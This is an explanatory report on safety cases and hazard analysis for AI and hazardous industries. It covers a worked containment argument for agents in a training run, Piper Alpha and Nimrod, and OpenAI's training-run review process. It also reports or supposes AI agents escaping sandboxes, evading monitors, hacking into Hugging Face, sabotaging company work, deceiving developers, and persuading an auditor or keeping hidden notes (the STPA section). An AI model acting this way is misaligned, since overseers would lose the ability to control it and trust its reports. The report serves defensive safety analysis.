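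| Sub-claim 1 | The agents' computers have no direct internet connection | An engineer tried to reach outside addresses from every machine and failed |
| Sub-claim 2 | No agent can get out through the internal services it uses, such as a store of software packages | Five security engineers attacked the services for two weeks and found no way through |
| Sub-claim 3 | If an agent tries to leave through a hole that the engineers missed, a monitor will stop the run in time | The monitor caught 96 of 100 staged escapes |
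| Argument | An agent can leave only directly or through a service, and the monitor covers missed holes | Network diagram |
| Open doubt | Somebody may update a service during the run | None yet |

The weak step is the inference from the engineers' attack to sub-claim 2. A competent reviewer would ask how likely the engineers were to find a hole if there was one. To estimate this, she could plant ten holes in a copy of the services and ask the engineers to search again. A reviewer who knows only that such attacks are good practice would probably accept the step without asking.

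Suppose they find five. If she had put the chance of a real hole at 30% beforehand, their failure to find one lowers it only to

0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 18%.

If they had found 95% of the planted holes, the chance would have dropped to about 2%. More generally, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much a piece of evidence adds to what people already believed, and whether it would fit the opposite claim equally well.

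Even if an agent is certain to find any hole, a monitor that misses 4% of escapes lowers the risk to 18% × 4%, or about 0.7%, provided the agent is no better at avoiding the monitor than the staged attackers were. The reviewer shouldn't accept that assumption without evidence, because the agent would already have found a hole that five engineers missed.

She should also notice that the engineers attacked the services before the run, and the run is meant to make the agents better at hacking, so by the third week the agents may be more skilled than the engineers. The company could repeat the attack every few days with the latest version of the model, and stop the run if the attack succeeds.

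### Piper Alpha and Nimrod

British nuclear operators had formal safety cases from 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The offshore industry adopted them after the disaster on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, the platform's night crew started a pump, not knowing that the day crew had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died.

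Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, criticised government inspectors for a superficial visit to the platform a few weeks before the explosion. Cullen recommended that every offshore operator write a safety case, first to satisfy itself that its installation was safe and then to show the regulator. Regulations of 1992 made this compulsory, and an installation could not operate unless the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its case, so inspectors could object without first finding a fault themselves.

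A later accident showed how the method can fail. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review concluded that fuel had probably reached a hot air duct, and that a careful safety case would have identified the danger.

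Haddon-Cave found that most of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Writing the safety case had therefore become a paper exercise, and neither its author, its reviewer nor the customer seriously tried to prove it wrong. BAE Systems presented its part of the work as finished when about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified. QinetiQ, the company that was supposed to provide independent advice, approved the work without examining it properly.

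### From the 2024 proposals to published arguments

In March 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI, built from four kinds of argument:

- **Inability:** the model is not capable of causing the harm.
- **Control:** the model might be capable of it, but safeguards would prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could get past the safeguards, but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
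- **Deference:** an AI adviser at least as credible as human experts judges the model to be safe.

They expected developers to need the later arguments as models became more powerful. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues, followed in October 2024. It argued that frontier developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It did not cover companies that build products on those systems.

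The UK's AI Security Institute also took up safety cases in 2024, and its researchers drafted templates. One is for arguing that a model is not capable of contributing to serious cyberattacks, and another, from early 2025, is for arguing that an agent working inside an AI company will not leak sensitive data. The second relies on a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and the researchers recognised that the safety case must then also justify confidence in the team's skill.

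Researchers have also asked how confident anyone can be in the top claim. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied Bloomfield and Rushby's method to an argument about cyberattacks. They found it hard to put numbers on their confidence, although trying to do so helped improve the argument. Overall confidence can also be low even when each step seems strong. If a case has ten necessary steps and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the total doubt could reach 50% in the worst case, and would still be about 40% if the steps were independent. In 2017, two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, reviewed methods for calculating this kind of confidence and showed that they could produce implausible results.

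Templates help newcomers begin, but they can also spread one author's mistake. Feakins and colleagues found such a mistake in the cyberattack template, which places evidence directly beneath the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", without an argument to connect the two. A developer who filled in the template could produce a case that looks complete but never explains why the tests justify such a broad claim.

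Some companies have published arguments of this kind about real models. In 2025 Google DeepMind tested whether current models could reason about their own situation and about how to avoid oversight well enough to deceive their developers in a harmful way. It found no worrying levels of either ability and explained how the results could support an inability argument. Such an argument no longer holds once models gain the ability in question. For example, OpenAI could not credibly have argued that its agents were unable to hack after they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

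Anthropic came closer to a complete case in October 2025, with a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic judged the risk of this leading to a catastrophe to be very low but not negligible. An internal team and METR both reviewed the report, and METR agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. Its criticism is useful because a reviewer who only wanted to approve the report would have had no reason to point out bad arguments for a conclusion it shared. By October, however, customers had been using the model for five months, so the review could not have affected the decision to release it.

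### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, stated that structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company called this goal an "aspirational north star" and conceded that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

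*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the review is meant to work. Once the safety document is ready, another member of the team writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team must reply. The document then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case, and OpenAI counts safety in performance reviews. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company should be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

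Several of these measures address what went wrong in the summer. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after a monitoring alert. Under the new guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI also recommends attacking its containment with versions of the model saved during training, and testing every service the model could touch, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. These tests would address the weak step in the example above.

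The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by customers. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that all the measures together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He was uneasy about working from a list of known problems. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempted escape as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

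His first doubt concerns the hardest part of writing a safety case, which is arguing that the measures are enough and that the list of dangers is complete. A list of good measures supplies only the lower levels of the case.

By November OpenAI had extended the idea. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Outsiders can't check the argument for any particular run from a description of this process.

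### Wrong risks, weak techniques and poor communication

At a November 2024 conference on frontier safety frameworks, Bloomfield and Rushby, who describe themselves as outsiders to AI, warned that AI assurance could address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks it does address, and fail to explain its claims to the public.

They objected that governments and companies had concentrated on catastrophes caused by malicious users without explaining how they chose which risks to address. Ordinary errors can also do great harm when enough people use a system. If a model gives dangerously wrong advice once in a million answers and produces a billion answers a day, it gives dangerous advice 1,000 times a day. Frontier developers cannot leave all such errors to the companies that build products on their models, because general-purpose assistants also reach the public directly.

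Bloomfield and Rushby base their criticism of the techniques on aviation. They report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to check that the software met its specification. Engineers had specified the wrong thing, usually because they had missed a hazard or misjudged the surroundings, as Boeing did with MCAS. The hardest work therefore comes before anyone tests the finished system. In AI, Bloomfield and Rushby found mostly testing and red teaming followed by adjustments to the same model, and they compared this to a fox guarding a henhouse. In their view, testing and red teaming provide very low confidence.

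They would put a simpler guard around the model and give engineers strong reasons to trust the guard. They also prefer arguments based on design to arguments based on probability. A civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material, so nobody needs to estimate how often it might. OpenAI's decision to train frontier models without live internet access is a step towards this kind of argument. Someone must still verify the separation, since Anthropic believed its test environments were offline when they were not.

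They want safety analyses to make clear what the risks are and who bears them. They also expect the evaluators to write a short summary that tells users why a system is safe and under what conditions, since safety cases are often very long.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept part of the developers' defence. They agree that the traditional process is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because the model has no fixed setting and nobody understands in detail how it works. They suggest analysing a few representative uses in full. Some of their criticism has become outdated since 2024, because companies now put more emphasis on monitoring and containment.

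Feakins and colleagues object more specifically that most AI proposals leave the safety case until the end of development, when developers argue that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. In older industries, engineers write the safety case throughout a system's life, starting before they build anything. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because of decisions its engineers made during design, and firing birds into it confirms only part of the safety argument. Feakins and colleagues add that unless AI developers adopt these industries' working methods, the success of safety cases elsewhere is no reason to expect them to work for AI.

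OpenAI's proposal partly answers this complaint by requiring the safety case during training. But reinforcement learning comes late in a model's development, after the company has chosen the design and most of the data. A developer that wanted to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the training data would have to decide earlier.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, has a different criticism of safety cases. Feakins and colleagues summarise his view as being that writing a safety case encourages bad reasoning, and that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Greenblatt's criticism seems right for a safety case written after the company has fixed the release date, because its author already knows which conclusion to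 reach.

### General models and particular uses

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain why AI researchers and safety engineers often misunderstand each other. Frontier developers work on what McDermid and colleagues call upstream safety. They study what a general model can do, such as whether it could evade human control or help someone make a weapon. Traditional engineers work on downstream safety, which concerns one system in one setting. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its grip because frail people may move unexpectedly. For the same robot in a factory, the most important safeguard may be a way for maintenance workers to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

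Good results on one kind of safety are weak evidence of the other. Suppose the supplier of the kick detector built it on a general-purpose model. Evidence that the model refuses to help with biological weapons would add nothing to the rig's safety case. It would be very useful to know how the model handles unfamiliar readings, but its developer may never have collected that evidence, because it had no reason to think about drilling.

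McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to get past a model's safeguards sometimes have success rates in the tens of percent, while engineers may aim for one dangerous failure in a million hours. Whether such a high success rate is unacceptable depends on what the model can do in its setting. It might hardly matter on a rig where only the driller can enter data.

They propose a safety case in four connected parts. The first covers the general model and its safeguards, the second covers any version adapted to a particular job, and the third covers the complete system. The fourth covers ethical questions such as fairness and who accepts the remaining risk. For the kick detector, the frontier developer would write the first part, the supplier the second and the rig owner the third. Each would have to state what it assumes about the others' work. This could prevent misunderstandings like the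 one Anthropic had with its contractor.

It is difficult to identify the specific hazards that a general weakness could cause. Developers know that models perform worse when conditions differ from their training data. For a car that moves from France to Germany, an engineer has to ask whether the road signs differ, and whether a difference in size changes the distance at which the car can read them. McDermid and colleagues leave open how to do this systematically for general-purpose models. They have also found it hard to analyse a component without knowing how it will be used. When they advised on an electric motor for cars, the hazards depended on whether a car had one, two or three motors.

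They doubt two of the four arguments that Clymer and colleagues proposed, inability and deference. Red teaming cannot strongly support an inability argument when nobody can see how the model works. A deference argument may fail because the AI adviser and the model it judges can share weaknesses, especially if they learned from the same data. A developer could reduce this danger by using a different model with different training data as the adviser. The same objection applies to AI monitors, so a company that relies on them needs to show that they don't miss the same things as the model they watch.

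### Who can reject the case

Writing a good safety case takes knowledge of the system, its hazards and the logic of the argument. Few people have all three, so the work usually needs a team. The team learns a great deal from writing the case, which is why Khlaaf objected to leaving the writing to software.

A reviewer needs to know enough to challenge the argument. In the example above, she had to understand network security, probability and how training changes a model. A process safety engineer might have overlooked the effect of training, and a machine-learning researcher might have multiplied the two probabilities without checking whether that was valid. A regulator can hire specialists for some of this work, but its own staff must know what to ask them and when to refuse. The regulator also needs legal power. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, for example, regulates the use of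 AI to plan voyages, but McDermid and colleagues say it has neither the authority nor the capacity to assess the underlying general model.

Even a competent reviewer may approve unsound safety cases if they have an incentive to do so. Suppose one safety case in five is unsound. If a reviewer rejects four-fifths of the unsound cases and approves the rest, about one in 21 approved cases is unsound, compared with one in five if the reviewer approves everything. Approval also makes people trust the unsound cases more, as QinetiQ's approval did for the Nimrod safety case.

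OpenAI's dissent report and vetoes are better than a review by the training team alone. But the dissenter and the executives all work for the company, and a long delay would hurt all of them. OpenAI also proposes giving auditors and a committee of its foundation's board access to the safety cases.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it inside OpenAI, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. These are well-chosen sub-claims, and outsiders will test them with access to unreleased models and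 training data.

Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

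These assessors are more independent than anyone on OpenAI's staff, and a critical report could embarrass the company into stopping a run. But OpenAI's executives hold the vetoes in the September guidelines. By contrast, an offshore installation cannot operate if the Health and Safety Executive refuses to accept its safety case. A reviewer without that power can expose a developer's ignorance but cannot require it to stop the project.

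### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent major accidents. British waters have had no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988, but safety cases were only one of the changes that followed it. For example, operators also had to fit emergency shutdown valves to their pipelines, and a new regulator took over. Major accidents are too rare for a study to separate the effects of these changes. Suppose an installation has a major accident once every 1,000 years on average, and safety cases halve that rate. A study would need about 45,000 installation-years with safety cases, and as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 300 installations in each group, that would take 150 years.

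Other industries offer only rough comparisons. Airliners have become extremely safe mainly through detailed airworthiness requirements, so a formal safety case is evidently not the only way to make a technology safe. Aviation authorities can write such requirements because they have decades of experience with similar aircraft. AI developers lack that kind of experience, so a safety case argued from first principles is more attractive but also harder to check.

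The best-known objection to safety cases concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that engineers should try to show that it is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that confirmation bias and complacency are the main dangers in assurance. They propose countering them with defeaters and counter-cases, in which somebody argues for the opposite conclusion.

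Clymer and colleagues made a similar suggestion: a red team would write a "risk case" for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case. McDermid and colleagues think this might have considerable merit. Feakins and colleagues are more sceptical, pointing out that risk cases began as a replacement for safety cases and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Habli co-wrote both the McDermid and Feakins papers. The two positions are compatible, because the ministry's rejection of risk cases as a replacement is little evidence of how well they would work alongside safety cases.

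OpenAI could provide better evidence fairly soon by publishing how many dissent reports led to a change in a training run, how many runs a veto stopped, and what the training teams had overlooked. If a year of dissent reports changed nothing, the most likely explanation would be that the safety cases had become a formality.

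## Trials of hazard analysis on AI systems and with AI tools

A safety case can only address known hazards, so it depends on the hazard analysis behind it. Feakins and colleagues find it unclear which hazardous events such an analysis should identify for frontier AI, and they see inconsistencies in how researchers approach the question. Older industries would use an established method. A few researchers have tried these methods on AI systems, and many more have asked language models to carry them out.

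Most of this work consists of demonstrations, in which someone applies a method and describes the result. This shows that the method is usable. To show that it finds more than an ordinary discussion would, researchers need a comparison, preferably an experiment that randomly assigns people to different methods.

### STPA applied to an AI agent inside a company

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) is the fullest published attempt at hazard analysis on frontier AI. It applies STPA to a safety case, published as a sketch by Korbak and colleagues, for an AI agent that runs research experiments inside an AI company. The agent can edit the company's code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The safety case has to show that the safeguards would stop the agent from sending secret code to outsiders.

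STPA starts with losses, the outcomes that the people concerned cannot accept. Mylius listed six, including stolen research, lower productivity and fines, and pursued the first. A hazard, in STPA, is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions. He pursued one of 18 listed hazards, that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, here that the agent must not send such data.

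The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Mylius's diagram includes the agent, the developers who maintain the safeguards, a weaker but trusted model that monitors the agent, a human auditor, and the software that passes work between them.

For every command, the analyst asks whether a hazard could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it would do harm, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. In STPA, a command that could lead to a hazard in one of these ways is an unsafe control action. Mylius numbers the commands up to at least 24, so the four questions produce about 100 boxes to fill in. One of his entries is that the developers shut the agent down too late after an attempted theft.

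Finally, the analyst looks for scenarios that would explain each unsafe control action, and Mylius worked through four. The shutdown could come late because managers want to finish an urgent project and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them. A command to clear the agent's memory could fail because of a bug, with nobody checking that it worked. The auditor could approve harmful work because the agent has persuaded them that it is harmless. The agent could also keep notes in files it has permission to edit. The late shutdown is a realistic worry, since OpenAI's tests continued for weeks in 2026 after staff saw the first warnings.

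Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, but his demonstration is weak evidence for this. Korbak and colleagues never meant their sketch to be exhaustive, so anyone who spent more time on it would probably have found something to add. The 18 hazards came from a threat model that Mylius assumed already existed, so STPA found possible causes of a known hazard rather than a new hazard. Nobody analysed the same system with another method for comparison, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have reached similar results.

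He also cites a trial at Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and fixing these early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is better evidence because the system was real and the time spent is known. But it is easier to connect a defect with an incident after the incident has happened, and one of the two people who reported the trial also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

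Mylius proposes that AI companies run their own pilot, in which one or two people would analyse a single threat with STPA, record their hours, and compare their findings with those from the company's existing process. The pilot would be more convincing if a second team spent the same number of hours on the existing process, because extra time alone can turn up new hazards.

### System safety and barrier management

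*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) makes the theoretical case for using such methods on AI. It applies seven lessons that Nancy Leveson drew from decades of automation in dangerous industries. Two of these are that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety and that operators' errors are a product of the environment they work in.

Dobbe writes that a controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act on the process, a way to observe its state, and an adequate model of how it behaves. He applies these four conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly with the help of a risk classification system. In his view, the system met none of the four. For example, it used illegitimate inputs and took no account of what a false accusation would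 do to a family.

The last condition also applies to people. The driller shares control with the kick detector and needs a fairly accurate idea of when the detector will fail.

Dobbe's argument is less convincing where it relies on the history of ordinary software. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, Leveson blamed flawed requirements for nearly all serious software accidents. A neural network may fail to meet a requirement even when engineers have written it correctly, so testing the component probably matters more than it did for the software she studied. Dobbe admits that the flexibility of AI makes these strategies hard to apply, and he reports no trial of them.

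In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), who all work in Equinor's safety technology unit, fit AI into the bow-tie diagram that oil companies already use. The diagram has the accident in the middle, the barriers that prevent it on the left and the barriers that limit its harm on the right. An AI system can be a barrier element, for example if it shuts down equipment. It can also monitor the condition of other barriers, or help people with a safety-critical task such as working out what is wrong when hundreds of alarms sound at once.

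The analyst then considers what could go wrong with the AI in its particular role. Possible problems include technical ones such as drift, interaction problems such as operators trusting the system too much, and organisational ones such as unclear responsibilities. This ties the assessment to one installation and its accident scenarios. Ringstad and colleagues say most approaches to AI risk fail to do this.

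The framework has not had a trial either, and according to the paper, practical tools for applying it still need work. The paper is more useful as evidence of what people at Equinor know. It calls for technology qualification throughout an AI system's life, and Equinor published it in the same year that Havtil found the company had not finished qualifying Novos.

### Language models as hazard analysts

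Researchers began testing ChatGPT on hazard analysis within months of its release. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, asked it for possible causes of hazards in three increasingly complex versions of a simple system. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that 64% of the responses contained useful information, and cites a 2024 study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 produced for an STPA. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models have improved so much.

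An early demonstration is still useful because it shows what the human analyst contributed. In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, Sujan, Slater and Crumpton used GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. Analysts use FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, to map everyday work as linked activities and examine how variations in one affect the others. When asked about emergency CT scans in an English hospital, Bard listed eight reasonable activities but left out how the patient gets from the emergency department to the scanner. The analyst noticed, and Bard then added three activities to fill the gap.

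The researchers had chosen this example because one of them already knew how these scans work. Bard also described variation mainly as mistakes and broken rules. It left out ordinary trade-offs, such as a radiologist who delays new requests to finish a difficult report. Someone who had never worked near a radiology department might have accepted both answers.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) report the clearest error rates for AI hazard analysis of process plants, in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same plant diagram and instructions, then compared the models' HAZOP worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' text, but only 19 to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of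 which at most about 13 would have been valid.

Similar text can describe opposite events. Changing "closed" to "open" in "High pressure in separator because outlet valve fails closed" leaves eight of the nine words the same but makes the sentence wrong, because an open outlet lowers the pressure. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) reports a related problem with general systems engineering documents. The AI-generated text closely resembled the experts', but it committed to requirements too early, gave unsupported estimates and specified too much.

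Lee and colleagues also found that the models mostly suggested procedures as safeguards. An engineer who accepted these suggestions could end up with a plant that depends heavily on people acting correctly. The hazard assessments at Macondo relied on people in the same way.

Risk ratings are another weak point. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of AI in failure mode and effects analysis, describes language models' scores for severity, occurrence and detection as inconsistent and in need of human validation. Because analysts multiply these scores, small inconsistencies can change which failure a team fixes first. For example, a failure scored 8, 3 and 5 gets 120, but if each score drops by one on a second attempt, it gets 56.

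Lee and colleagues published in February 2026 but tested older models, so newer models may well do better. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool that uses more recent models. For each controller and command, the tool creates a box for every kind of unsafe control action, and the model must fill the box or explain why that kind doesn't apply. The tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system with models from five vendors.

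Tetteh and colleagues then had the tool analyse its own design, to see whether it would arrive at the rules they had written for such tools. A pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 18 of the 21 rules about the content of an analysis and all eight about matters such as record-keeping. A weaker pair recovered 12 and three respectively. This suggests that better models help, but the scoring program searched for particular wording, so a match shows only that a topic came up, not that it was analysed correctly. An AI judge used as a cross-check agreed only modestly with the program. The researchers also report that an earlier, more impressive result disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings.

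The boxes prevent a model from skipping a question about a command in the diagram, but they cannot help if the model leaves a controller out of the diagram, because a missing controller has no boxes. The missing hospital transfer was this kind of omission.

*SAFARI* (2026) provides a better source of reference answers. This benchmark tests how well several frontier models describe and rate hazardous events, using hazard analyses from real industrial projects for comparison. Even real analyses are imperfect reference answers, because experienced engineers often disagree. A model could lose marks for finding a valid hazard that the original team missed.

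*Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) reports a workflow that writes about 200 rows of a HAZOP worksheet in 20 minutes. Its accuracy was harder to demonstrate than its speed, because Liang and Sin had too few industrial worksheets to check the rows against and relied on experts' opinions instead. They want engineers to spend their time reviewing the draft instead of writing it. If each row took three minutes to review, the whole draft would take ten hours, so most of the work would be review, and most of the safety benefit would depend on how well people did it.

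### Whether an AI draft narrows the search

Siddique argues that reading an AI draft first can make an engineer worse at finding what the draft left out. The engineer starts to think in the draft's categories, spends most of the time checking its contents, and doubts any hazard the AI didn't mention. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the review. Siddique calls the combined effect a "competence shadow".

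The paper turns this into a formula. Let *a* be the share of hazards the AI finds, *h* the share an engineer would find alone, and *s* the fraction of the engineer's ability that survives reading the draft. For one reviewer, the share found is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *h*.

Siddique assumes that the AI finds 65% of the hazards and that the engineer, working without it, finds 85%. He sets *s* at about 0.10 by multiplying four further assumptions: 0.8 for the draft's categories, 0.3 for attention, 0.7 for self-doubt and 0.6 for lost time. Together they find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85, or about 68%, well below the engineer's 85% without help.

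The formula follows from the assumptions, but Siddique measured none of the numbers and says so. The formula also assumes that the reviewer never discards a valid hazard from the draft, and it gives a missed blowout the same weight as a missed minor leak.

Siddique compares this arrangement with three others, but reduces the available time only for the engineer who reviews a draft. The table uses his formulas but applies to every arrangement his rule that 40% less time means 40% less is found.

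| Arrangement | Hazards found with full time | Hazards found with 40% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer, no AI | 85% | 51% |
| AI drafts, one engineer reviews | 70% | 68% |
| Engineer does the analysis, AI only formats and cross-references | 84% | 50% |
| Engineer goes first, AI then looks for gaps | 90% | 67% |
| Three engineers and an AI work separately, then combine results | 88% | 85% |

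The draft does harm when the engineer has full time but helps when the engineer has less. With less time, starting with the engineer also has no advantage over starting with the AI. A company that has already cut its schedule might therefore be right to use a draft, although restoring the time would be better. The rule about time is doubtful, because people probably find the obvious hazards first and would lose less than 40%.

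The good result for separate work comes almost entirely from having three engineers, since the same formula gives about 88% without the AI. Siddique also says that a rushed review would match an unhurried engineer if the AI found at least 74% of the hazards, but his formula puts that threshold at 84%. Some newer models may already reach 84% on familiar kinds of equipment. The AI's draft would then help on average, but reviewers would still be least likely to look for the hazards it missed.

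Siddique's evidence from people is a 2023 field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's ability. But the consultants were not safety engineers, and they may have done badly because they accepted wrong answers, which is different from failing to look for answers the AI left out.

Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers carry out hazard analyses under each arrangement. Researchers could plant known hazards in a design and randomly assign engineers to work alone or from an AI draft. If individual engineers' results typically varied by 15 percentage points, about 14 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 17-point loss. Detecting a five-point gain would take about 140 in each group. The researchers should separately count the planted hazards missing from the draft,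 since an overall score could hide the effect Siddique describes.

### Can a tool supply missing competence?

Hong and colleagues hope that language models will guide software engineers and data scientists with little safety training through a hazard analysis. This is realistic for some gaps in knowledge. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes hazards that the wider profession knows about from those nobody has recognised yet. A model trained on a great deal of text can help an analyst identify the first kind. The kick detector's developers might well learn from it about the hazard of a manual override that shares hardware with the AI. They could then check their own hardware drawings without being experts in barriers.

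But a model can't take into account that a particular crew moves mud between tanks without recording it, unless somebody mentions it. Developers who don't know why this matters are unlikely to mention it. Siddique likewise expects AI to contribute mostly knowledge of standards, and much less operational experience, understanding of the setting or judgement.

The developers would also have to decide which suggestions to reject. In the trial by Lee and colleagues, at least 63% of each model's scenarios were invalid, and someone who cannot read a plant diagram is unlikely to know which. Omissions are even harder to notice because the text contains no sign of them. A newcomer could more safely use the tool to prepare questions for a process engineer, who would then judge the answers. Ideally, the engineer should list the main hazards before seeing the draft.

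Analysts also have to learn a hazard analysis method. Mylius thinks that someone who already works in system safety could learn enough STPA for a pilot within a few weeks. That estimate does not cover a machine-learning engineer, who would also have to learn how the plant works and how it can fail.

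## Training, qualifications and certification

Machine-learning engineers who join a project in a hazardous plant have to learn how the plant can fail, and their employers need a way to check that they have. Courses and certificates usually meet these needs. But buyers can easily misread a certificate, because it may cover a person, a product, a management system or an auditor.

### What each kind of certificate proves

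| Subject of the certificate | What the certifier examines | What a buyer can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Training, experience and exam answers | The person knew the syllabus on the day of the exam | Whether the person can do this job in this plant |
| A product | Design and test evidence, against a standard | One version met the standard under stated conditions | Whether it suits the buyer's plant, and whether the next version still meets the standard |
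| A management system | Procedures, and a sample of records | The company has an orderly process and follows it | Whether any particular product is safe |
| An auditor | Skills, experience and independence | Somebody has checked that the auditor is fit for this kind of work | Whether a given audit was thorough |

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), notes that an outside body has certified the firm's quality management system to ISO 9001. This is a reason to think Adelard reviewed its drafts properly, but it doesn't show whether its advice on AI is right.

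### How a company manages competence

The fullest British guidance on competence predates modern AI. HSE's *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007), issued jointly with two professional bodies, covers everyone whose work affects a safety-related system, including suppliers and the managers who make financial decisions. Companies don't have to follow it, but one that does will normally be doing enough to comply with the law that HSE enforces. The core of the process has five steps:

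1. List the activities on which safety depends, and what could happen if somebody did each one badly.
2. Group the activities into roles, and write criteria for the knowledge, skills, experience and behaviour each role needs.
3. Assess each person against the criteria, using evidence from their work.
4. Give people only the work that the assessment supports, and supervise those who fall slightly short.
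5. Monitor how they perform, and reassess them before the assessment expires or when the job changes.

The guidance gives the example of an engineer being assessed for software work on shutdown systems. He presents a sound design for a car factory controller, and the assessor records that he is an experienced designer with no specific expertise in shutdown systems. A recruiter might have seen only his years of experience with control software.

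Developers can lack knowledge they need even when they move within one industry. According to HSE, someone competent to write engine management software may not know how a computer-based suspension system fails, and is not fully competent to write software for one until they do. A developer who moves from shopping recommendations to well control has much more to learn.

For the kick detector, one role might be choosing which wells to test the model on. The criteria could include explaining how a kick develops and spotting test cases that are not independent. An assessor could ask a data scientist to defend a real test plan, and might then record that she can design the tests alone, that a well engineer must approve her list of rare conditions, and that the assessment expires if the model is given control of the blowout preventer. This record would be much more informative than a mention of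 safety training on her CV.

People are often unaware of their limits when they start a new task. HSE warns that this can happen again after years of good work, because the technology has changed or they have picked up bad habits. Self-assessment is therefore useful only alongside other evidence. When somebody performs badly, the guidance tells the company to look for causes such as commercial pressure to cut corners, as well as personal ones. It also asks companies to consider new measures that would make them less dependent on competence. On the rig, a simple automatic shutdown would mean that less depends on the driller's judgement of the model.

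### What the people who supervise AI need to know

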